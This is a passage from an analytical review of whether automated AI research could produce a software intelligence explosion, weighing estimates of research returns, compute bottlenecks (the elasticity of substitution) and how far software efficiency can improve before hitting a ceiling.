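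A direct comparison of two models is easier to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The review derives gains of two- to fivefold a year from the relation between training compute and MMLU scores.

The laboratory-based method divides by the growth of effort, so the effect of these rates on r is easy to calculate. The table holds the growth of effort at 1.15 a year.

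| Annual gain in efficiency | Growth rate, g_A | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 20-fold | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 50-fold | 3.91 | 3.40 |

On these inputs, r reaches 1 when efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. According to the review, replacing threefold with tenfold progress should raise estimates of r "several-fold". Under this method r only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the annual gain, but doubling moves it from just below the threshold of 1 to well above it. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

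But using the tenfold figure this way may exaggerate r. The figure includes post-training, which has become much more important recently, and the review's author is unsure how fast software improved before then. Combining the latest rate of progress with average growth in effort over several years would mix two periods. The measure of effort would also have to include everyone who worked on post-training, many of them outside the AI companies.

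Assuming a constant rate of progress can mislead even without such a mismatch. Suppose efficiency improved twofold a year in the first half of a period and 4.5-fold a year in the second. The average, threefold a year, gives an estimate of 0.96 for r, while the two halves taken separately give 0.60 and 1.31. The estimate from the average is too low if the acceleration was a lasting response to greater effort, but the estimate from the second half is too high if the acceleration came from a single discovery, such as training models to reason at length.

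Other errors in measuring progress have a clearer direction. Studies that cover only pretraining miss the gains from post-training, so they underestimate both progress and r. Developers who tune their models to well-known benchmarks push the estimates up, because scores then improve faster than performance on real work. Epoch AI expects this effect to be modest, since models generalize to some extent beyond the benchmarks.

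### Better data or better algorithms?

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had become ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Part of the explanation may be that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI attributes another part to better training data.

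The review draws on researcher Beren Millidge's argument that data account for most of the progress. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by AI models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. They also pay other companies to produce data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

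Work on data improves AI, but a count of AI researchers leaves most of it out. If spending on data has grown faster than the effort analysts do count, their estimates of r are too high. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year and better data account for half of the doublings. If the measure of effort covers only the research behind the other half, the appropriate r for that research is 1.0 instead of 2.0.

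Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a different error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used for the larger model. A software intelligence explosion would need improvements that let a developer train a more capable model than its current best with the same compute. Distillation only reduces the compute needed for abilities that models already have.

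Better data can explain only some of the measured progress. Some of the studies that found rapid progress tried to exclude distilled models and those trained on AI-written text. Ho and Whitfill also point out that AIs doing research could improve data by checking and filtering it or building practice environments. If they can do this without human help, better data are part of the feedback loop. The analyst should then count work on data as research effort instead of removing its results from the measure of progress.

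### Cheaper AI or smarter AI?

A software improvement can let an AI system run on less compute or do its work better. The threshold of 1 applies only on a scale that tracks AI labor, so the analyst has to convert both kinds of gain to that scale.

The simpler choice is to count only reductions in the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance. Tadepalli's main evidence is an estimate of how quickly this compute has fallen for models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The estimate is based on the prices of openly available models, with the effect of better hardware removed. It implies that efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.17 a year, or about 3.2-fold annually. Combined with the laboratory-based growth in effort, this gives an r of 1.02. Tadepalli's own calculation, which combines several measures and counts only staff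 as effort, gives 1.07.

Raw prices suggest faster progress than the eight-month doubling time estimated for training. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the cost of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, or fell about tenfold a year. But part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months, between the two figures.

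Estimates that count only reductions in the cost of AI probably leave out the more valuable gains, which are in capability. Eth and Davidson observe that GPT-4, which was more capable than GPT-3.5, generally excited developers more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly a faster and cheaper version of GPT-3.5.

It is difficult to compare the value of better-trained models with that of more researchers. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as doubling the effective compute used to train a model, where effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2, which produces the first and largest adjustment in its estimate.

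That figure compares small experiments and differences between people with improvements in AI systems that may outperform any human researcher. Ho and Whitfill are unsure whether correcting for this would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might be extremely useful in research, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

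Estimates from late 2026 have not settled whether progress would speed up or slow down after full automation. In September, Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's central values of r for three fields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculated that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else held back research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But those values come from counts of papers. The laboratory-based value of 0.96 would imply that progress gradually slows, even before any correction for fixed compute.

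Cunningham and colleagues instead measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmark scores. They ask how much one more point on the index would have to raise research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that Anthropic would meet this condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the past two years of AI progress suggests that the actual gain is smaller. This approach avoids converting smarter models into a number of copies, but a point on the index may not add the same amount to research at every level of capability.

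## Can the compute bottleneck be measured while compute and staff grow together?

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI weights compute at about two-thirds and staff at about one-third. These weights describe the mix of inputs that OpenAI used in 2024. After full automation, AI labor might grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips hardly changed, a mix no AI company has ever worked with. The elasticity of substitution (σ) would then determine how much the extra labor achieved.

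### Why equal growth hides σ

The production function from the first section combines research labor L and experiment compute C into research effort R:

R = [a · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If both inputs, measured relative to their starting levels, rise x-fold, the same term, x^((σ−1)/σ), multiplies each weight. The weights add up to 1, so their sum is now that term. The outer exponent turns it back into x, so R = x for any σ. The table shows the result for equal weights (a = 0.5).

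| Change in inputs | Effort at σ = 2 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor and compute both rise 100-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Labor rises 100-fold, compute stays fixed | 30-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| Labor rises 10,000-fold, compute stays fixed | 2,550-fold | 100-fold | 2-fold |

A forecaster who had seen only the first row could not choose between the columns.

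Staff and compute don't grow exactly in step, but their growth rates differ too little to help much with the measurement. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff would grow about 13-fold over three years and its compute spending about 49-fold. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort would grow 28-fold at σ = 2, 25-fold at σ = 1 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. The corresponding growth rates are 1.11, 1.07 and 1.00 a year. Estimates of how fast efficiency improved run from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so nobody could detect such a small difference in the record of progress.

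A company's budget can be used to estimate s, the quantity from the first section. If the company minimizes its costs, the last dollar it spends on staff adds as much research effort as the last dollar it spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. For labor, that percentage is s, and OpenAI's 2024 budget gives a value of about one-third. But σ determines how s changes when the mix of inputs changes, so it can't be estimated from a single budget, which has only one mix.

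### What prices can add

To see how companies change their mix, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how they respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor. A cost-minimizing company would raise its compute per worker by a factor of 10^σ, which is about 3-fold at σ = 0.5, 10-fold at σ = 1 and 100-fold at σ = 2. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope σ:

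ln(C/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This method needs no measure of algorithmic progress, which is a real advantage when estimates of that progress differ so much.

Whitfill and Wu fitted the line to 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took some of the wages from company accounts and most of the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting chips. They had no records of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

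They tried two versions of the production function. The first combines labor with raw compute. The second combines labor with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The second version makes sense if researchers can't trust a result until they have tested it near full scale, because each useful experiment then needs more compute as the largest models grow.

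| Input combined with labor | Estimate of σ | 95% interval from the basic standard error | 95% interval allowing for errors in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 1.91 to 3.25 | 1.30 to 3.87 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.45 to 0.24 | −0.92 to 0.72 |

The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are probably too narrow because the data cover only four companies. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI labor could easily replace compute if σ were 2.58, but if σ were 0, more labor would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rose.

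### Why the two estimates disagree

Both versions use the same companies and years. Over the period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Spending a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than the price of computation fell. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on an input as it becomes more expensive probably can't easily replace it with labor.

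Whitfill and Wu point out that the first version has better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely.

This check is weaker than it looks because research compute is always one-third of training compute in the data, which puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Only the number of staff remains to be explained, so the estimate of σ depends on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when labor was relatively expensive. They did not, so the estimate was near zero. The overlap also helps explain why the second regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

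The assumed ratio is also a problem for the theory, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. An error in the assumed ratio could bias both estimates if the true ratio drifted as the companies grew, but if the true ratio stayed the same, the constant in the equation would absorb the error.

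The first estimate also depends on details of the data. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where compute eventually becomes a hard limit. The estimates for near-frontier experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the published checks, though they all use a similarly rough measure of research compute.

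### The same problem in economics

Economists have tried for decades to measure σ between labor and physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden showed in 1965 that σ can't be separated from biased technical change, progress that makes one input more productive relative to the other, using smooth records over time. Any value of σ can fit one economy's history of output, inputs and prices under some pattern of technical change. They published the result with Miguel Rodriguez in 1978.

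Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this to estimating a demand curve from past prices and sales. If sales rose while the price fell, buyers may have responded to the lower price, or they may have come to want more of the product at any price. Similarly, a company may buy more compute per worker because compute is cheaper or because new methods make compute more useful.

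For AI research, suppose compute becomes cheaper relative to labor at a rate p, while its productivity in research grows at a rate g relative to labor's. Cost minimization then implies that the slope b of the line through the data is related to σ as follows:

b − 1 = (σ − 1) · (1 + g/p)

If g is zero, b equals σ. Otherwise, the same slope fits many values of σ. The table takes the slope of 2.58 from the raw-compute regression and assumes, for illustration, that p is 0.4 a year.

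| Assumption about compute's productivity in research | g | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| It grows at the same rate as labor's | 0 | 2.58 |
| It triples each year relative to labor's, because better algorithms make experiments cheaper | 1.1 | 1.42 |
| It falls as the largest models grow 4.1-fold a year, because useful experiments must grow with them | −1.41 | 0.37 |

The first and last rows correspond roughly to Whitfill and Wu's two versions. The disagreement between the versions is therefore an example of the problem Diamond and McFadden identified, and more years of the same kind of data would not resolve it. Resolving it would require separate evidence of how the compute needed for a useful experiment has changed.

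Studies often get around the problem by assuming that technical change follows a simple trend. They usually find σ below 1, but Grossman and Oberfield object that the assumption can't be tested without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb the slow changes in prices and inputs, so that the estimates reflect only short-run responses, which tend to be weaker than long-run ones.

A more elaborate approach estimates the production function together with the equations for how much of each input companies buy. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) found conditions under which this recovers both σ and the bias in simulations, where the researcher knows that the model is correct. *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* (Stewart and Li) applied the approach to real Canadian data for 1961–2012, with less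 success. Several different sets of parameters each fit about as well as any similar set, and the model could not clearly separate substitution from technical change.

Comparisons between countries use larger and longer-lasting price differences, but they still need assumptions about technology. One prominent study of this kind found σ above 1. A later study used similar techniques but selected data differently and adjusted for interest rates, and it found σ slightly below 1.

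The most convincing estimates come from individual factories, because local wages often change for reasons unrelated to a factory's technology. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) used US census data covering more than 180,000 plants a year and found a σ of about 0.5 within the average plant and about 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The figure for manufacturing is higher because, when wages rise, plants that rely more on machines also gain customers from plants that rely more on workers.

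Even if each line of AI research needed labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions, abundant AI labor could favor the lines that need little compute, making σ higher for the whole field than for any one line. But there is little natural variation from which to estimate σ, because AI research has only a handful of leading companies, and they buy similar chips and compete for the same staff. Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an outside source of variation and estimated σ at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. This addresses one source of bias but doesn't settle which version is right. The lack of natural variation is one reason researchers have proposed giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

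### From factories to abundant AI labor

Researchers at Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure of 0.7 to argue that compute would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument by asking how fast progress could become with unlimited AI labor and fixed compute. When σ is below 1, the production function gives a maximum for research effort, relative to its starting level:

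maximum effort = (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the speed of progress is proportional to effort, this is also the maximum speed-up.

| σ | Maximum with equal weights | Maximum if labor's weight is one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 or more | None | None |

Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below about 30 times doubtful, because unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller tests and optimize every part of the software. Assuming equal weights, it therefore thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

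The conclusion depends heavily on the weights. With labor's weight at one-third, as OpenAI's budget suggests, a σ of 0.83 gives a maximum of only 7.6. A forecaster who found any maximum below 30 implausible would then need a σ of at least 0.89. A σ chosen this way is only as reliable as the forecaster's intuition about the maximum speed.

Forethought also objects to using the manufacturing estimates at all. In typical studies the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, but in an intelligence explosion it could change by several orders of magnitude. Economists chose the constant-elasticity formula partly because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a strong reason to distrust a forecast based on 0.7, but it does not favor a higher value over a lower one. σ could fall as labor became more abundant if researchers used up the easy ways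 of saving compute first.

A better reason to expect a higher σ is that long-run estimates tend to exceed short-run ones. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people eventually invent production methods suited to whatever is plentiful. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. They might be able to redesign experiments that quickly, but they would still have to wait for experimental results to learn whether the new methods worked.

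Factory studies measure the effect of employing more workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how progress would change if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was that it would be six times as fast. This suggests that better researchers could get much more out of the same compute, though the survey was small and none of the respondents had experienced such a situation.

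Forethought also objects that researchers need experiments, and the number of experiments can grow even if compute is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software would then increase both inputs.

Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and better algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments if the company uses the gains to make its largest models more capable. Forethought disputes this need, arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently did not. But the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which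 could have hidden a growing shortage of experiments. A company could also stop making its largest models bigger for a while and use the compute this frees for research, but historical records contain little evidence about that option.

Forethought concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. With equal weights and 1,000 times as much labor, effort rises 32-fold at σ = 1 and 10-fold at σ = 0.83, so progress becomes much faster either way. But progress keeps accelerating only if r · s is greater than 1, and s falls long before the speed-up reaches its maximum.

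| Growth in AI labor, at σ = 0.83 and equal weights | s | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 100-fold | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.20 | 5.0 |

Published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 3.5. If the number of experiments were fixed, a σ of 0.83 would therefore allow a large jump in speed when AI took over the research, but the acceleration would probably fade early. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

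### What fixed compute does to r

Most estimates of r in the previous section don't account for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction is to assume that σ is 1 and multiply r by labor's share, which is about one-third.

| Estimate by Ho and Whitfill | r | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |

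All three central values are now well below 1. Even the top of the range for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07. An explosion is therefore unlikely on these figures, although AI labor would still speed up research.

The size of the correction depends on σ. If σ is above 1, AI labor eventually supplies nearly all of the research effort. With a σ of 2, for example, s would rise from one-third to 0.83 after a 100-fold increase in labor. Whitfill and Wu find that explosive growth in this case requires the uncorrected r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, s falls towards zero, and lasting explosive growth would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. That would produce an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

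The correction would also disappear if better software multiplied the number of useful experiments as fast as it multiplied AI researchers. Both inputs would then grow in proportion to A, and so would research effort. The corrected value for OpenAI could therefore be anywhere between nearly zero and the original 0.96, depending on σ and on which experiments researchers need.

Estimates based on papers may need a larger correction than the one in the table, because paper counts also don't reflect the past growth of compute. At the growth rates Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, an analyst who measured effort by staff alone would need to multiply r by about a quarter instead of a third.

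### Does better software need bigger training runs?

Compute could also hold back progress after the research is done, if new algorithms help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to explain an earlier estimate that the compute needed to train a language model fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

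They first removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older type of neural network that language models used before 2017. The actual improvement was 7.9-fold, because the gains overlapped. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

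They then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they compared. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which also matters more at large scales, adds a factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

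The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters. They also found little published work on how best to scale up LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with Transformers. Their tests leave out data, reasoning models and everything discovered after 2023. But the difference in scaling between the two architectures appears within the range they tested, so it doesn't rest on extrapolation alone.

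Some of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may have come from applying one discovery to ever larger training runs. A series of growing Transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who divides the 63% rate by the growth of research effort would credit researchers with progress that would stop if compute stopped growing.

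Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with two formulas for AI capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A · T

capability = min(A, T) · T

In the second, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A and T start out equal and both double every year. Capability then quadruples every year under either formula, so data from those years could not distinguish the two. Now suppose T stops growing and automated research makes A 1,000 times better. Capability rises 1,000-fold under the first formula and stays the same under the second. As with σ, data from years when both inputs grow together can't identify the parameter that matters once one of them stops growing.

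Scale could limit discovery too. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm with large benefits at full scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. That would support the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which researchers need near-frontier experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so researchers did not need training runs as large as today's to notice its advantage.

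Direct evidence also suggests that many discoveries need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. But that half may not account for half of the progress, since a few large changes may have produced most of the gains. The compute required also doubled each year among innovations that used significant resources.

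If past progress did depend on scale, this may be because researchers expected more compute and looked for algorithms suited to large runs. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which researchers knew how to build superintelligence but lacked the compute. They suggest we don't live in that world because researchers short of compute would have little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might concentrate on small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. But university groups can also adapt methods that companies discovered with far more compute, so their success doesn't show how quickly the whole field could advance without new chips.

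## Can early data show how far AI software can improve before it reaches a limit?

With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could keep improving software only until it reached the efficiency ceiling. Of the three main unknowns, the ceiling is the hardest to estimate from past progress, because a distant ceiling may have almost no effect on growth.

### How a ceiling changes early growth

Let efficiency A equal 1 today, and let K be the ceiling. Biologists often describe growth towards a limit with the logistic formula:

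growth rate of A = g · (1 − A/K)

If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's efficiency, software efficiency now grows at 99.9% of the rate it would have without a limit, compared with 99.9999% if the ceiling is 1,000,000 times today's efficiency, a difference of only 0.1%. If software would otherwise become three times as efficient each year, the lower ceiling would reduce the annual gain to 2.997-fold, but published estimates of the actual gain range from twofold to fiftyfold.

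A ceiling would slow growth only slightly for years. At threefold annual progress, growth would fall 10% below g after about four years with the lower ceiling and after more than ten years with the higher one. It would fall to half of g only when software was one doubling from the ceiling.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a logarithmic formula instead:

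growth rate of A = g · (1 − ln A/ln K)

Growth now falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency, so the ceiling visibly slows growth from the start. The table shows how much slower than today growth would be if research effort rose only enough to offset the ordinary increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Gain in efficiency | Logistic, K = 1,000 | Logistic, K = 1,000,000 | Logarithmic, K = 1,000 | Logarithmic, K = 1,000,000 |
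|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 16% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 0.9% | 0.0009% | 33% | 17% |
| 100-fold | 10% | 0.01% | 67% | 33% |

The estimated limit can depend far more on the choice of formula than on the data. If an analyst measured a slowdown of 0.9% after a tenfold gain, the logistic formula would put the limit at 1,000 times today's efficiency, while the logarithmic formula would put it at about 10^111 times. Researchers can't check which formula is closer to the truth because nobody has watched AI software as a whole approach its limit.

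Even if the logarithmic formula is right, a slowdown of 8% or 16% would be hard to detect, because estimates of software progress are so uncertain.

A slowdown could also come from ordinary diminishing returns, which β measures in the law of motion. If research effort is constant, a logarithmic ceiling at 1,000 times the starting efficiency, without diminishing returns, would slow growth by 16% after a tripling of efficiency and by 33% after a tenfold gain. With no ceiling and a β of 0.145, growth would slow by 15% and 28%. The two explanations predict clearly different growth rates only after larger gains. After a 1,000-fold gain, progress would have stopped under the ceiling but would continue at 37% of its original rate under diminishing returns.

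Uncertainty about β is much larger than this difference. *GATE* allows values from 0.1 to 1, which would slow growth by 10% to 67% after one tripling at constant effort. An analyst would need to know β precisely before attributing the rest of a slowdown to a ceiling.

### Forecasting where a curve will level off

Biologists face the same problem when they try to predict the final size of a growing population or tumor. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows that logistic growth is almost exactly exponential while the population is far below its limit, so early data do not identify the limit. In simulations with 22 early measurements, researchers could estimate the growth rate but little else.

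Slightly later data can still leave the limit very uncertain. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle stages of logistic growth identified the limit in principle, but the confidence region was extremely wide. Experiments also need to be done late. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers temporarily changing the limit, for example by altering a population's living conditions. Doing this early revealed little, because the limit had little influence on growth at that stage.

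Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to active COVID-19 cases in Spain from March 1 to March 29, 2020. The model, which included people entering and leaving confinement, matched the data well, but its 95% range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the confinement measures would bring the epidemic to a peak, and cases then peaked around April 18.

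Spain tightened its lockdown on March 30, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the earlier measures. But Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data from their own model, and data from the growth phase alone still left a wide range of possible futures, so poor data was not the only source of uncertainty. Adding more data did not always narrow the range.

They also found that the curve bent downwards whether or not the epidemic was coming under control. If confinement slowed the spread without stopping it, the bend was only a change from fast to slower exponential growth. The curve of AI progress could bend the same way if companies hired more slowly, and an analyst might mistake the bend for an approaching ceiling.

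If AI software improved along a logistic curve, a forecaster would learn its ceiling with only about one doubling left. The turning point of a logistic curve, where growth is fastest, comes at half the final level, and in epidemics the final size becomes clearer around that point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examined the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015–2016 and found that estimates of the final size stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point, when new cases stop rising.

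The Zika researchers could improve their forecasts with the outside knowledge that mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May and that an epidemic can't infect more people than live in the country. AI forecasters have no comparable knowledge of when software improvement will slow or how far it can go.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which levels off at a limit, to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take human experts. The data came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which had found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019. The fitted curve's turning point had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

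Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But they acknowledge that the comparison favored their curve, because METR had fitted its own to the logarithm of the time horizon. They concluded that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

The logistic fit implies that time horizons would never exceed twice their level of June 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of four minutes. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about an hour by June 2025, so the implied ceiling was probably no more than a few hours. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the logistic curve, despite its smaller error, was wrong about the ceiling within about a year.

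Ge and colleagues also give a reason such forecasts can fail. They prove that if capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-shaped curve, total growth can look exponential until the last technology levels off. In their model, base language models passed their turning point in November 2024, but reasoning kept overall progress going. Another breakthrough on that scale would postpone the plateau again. The total efficiency ceiling includes the gains from all future breakthroughs, and data on existing technologies can't show how many remain.

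### Estimating the distance without a trend

Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, estimate how far AI software is from its limit without extrapolating past progress. They compare the compute needed to train an AI system with the compute a human brain uses to learn, and guess how much more efficient learning could become.

They estimate that the brain performs 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, and that the trained system does as much useful work per unit of compute as a human expert. On these figures, AI training is 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less efficient than human learning. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

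They then list seven ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's.

| Possible improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| More data, since the brain has far more connections than experiences | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better explanations and examples | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the advantages of the most able humans | 3- to 10-fold |
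| Better basic learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
| Faster and richer communication between AI systems | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplying the lower figures gives about 7,000, and multiplying the upper ones gives about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought 10^14 seemed extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they reduced the upper end to 10^10. Including the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research.

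The widest entry comes from a rule that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections but processes only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if each second counts as one piece, so by this rule it would need two million times more data. But a second of sight and sound may contain much more than one piece of data, and Forethought concedes that the brain may follow a different rule. Without this entry, the remaining gains range from about 700-fold to a billionfold.

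The comparison with human learning also depends on the assumed size of the AI training run. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same figure for the brain but assumes a run of 10^29 operations, which makes the gap five orders of magnitude. Its total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude. *GATE* cites an older median estimate of 10^36 operations for training human-level AI, which makes the gap 12 orders of magnitude before counting any improvement on the brain.

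Developers will find it easier to estimate the gap between AI and human learning as full automation approaches, because they will know how much compute they used to train their systems. They will have to guess at the possible gains beyond human learning for longer.

*GATE* uses a much lower ceiling, 100,000 times the efficiency of software in early 2025, which it calls "highly speculative", and considers values from 50 to 10^8. One argument for this ceiling is that algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and another four seem more likely than not. This gives a plausible minimum for future progress, but it doesn't show that progress would stop soon afterwards.

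### How the forecast changes with the distance

Forethought estimates that the ceiling on software improvement is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, with probability spread evenly across that range. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the range equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Forethought's estimate implies a 40% chance that the ceiling is less than ten orders of magnitude away, in which case better software alone can't provide ten years of progress, however fast it improves. Fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away, unless AI found a radically new way to advance.

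The distance to the ceiling also affects how long progress can accelerate. The table uses Forethought's rule that r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, and shows results for two starting values of r. The peak speeds also depend on Forethought's central assumptions about how much research speeds up with extra labor.

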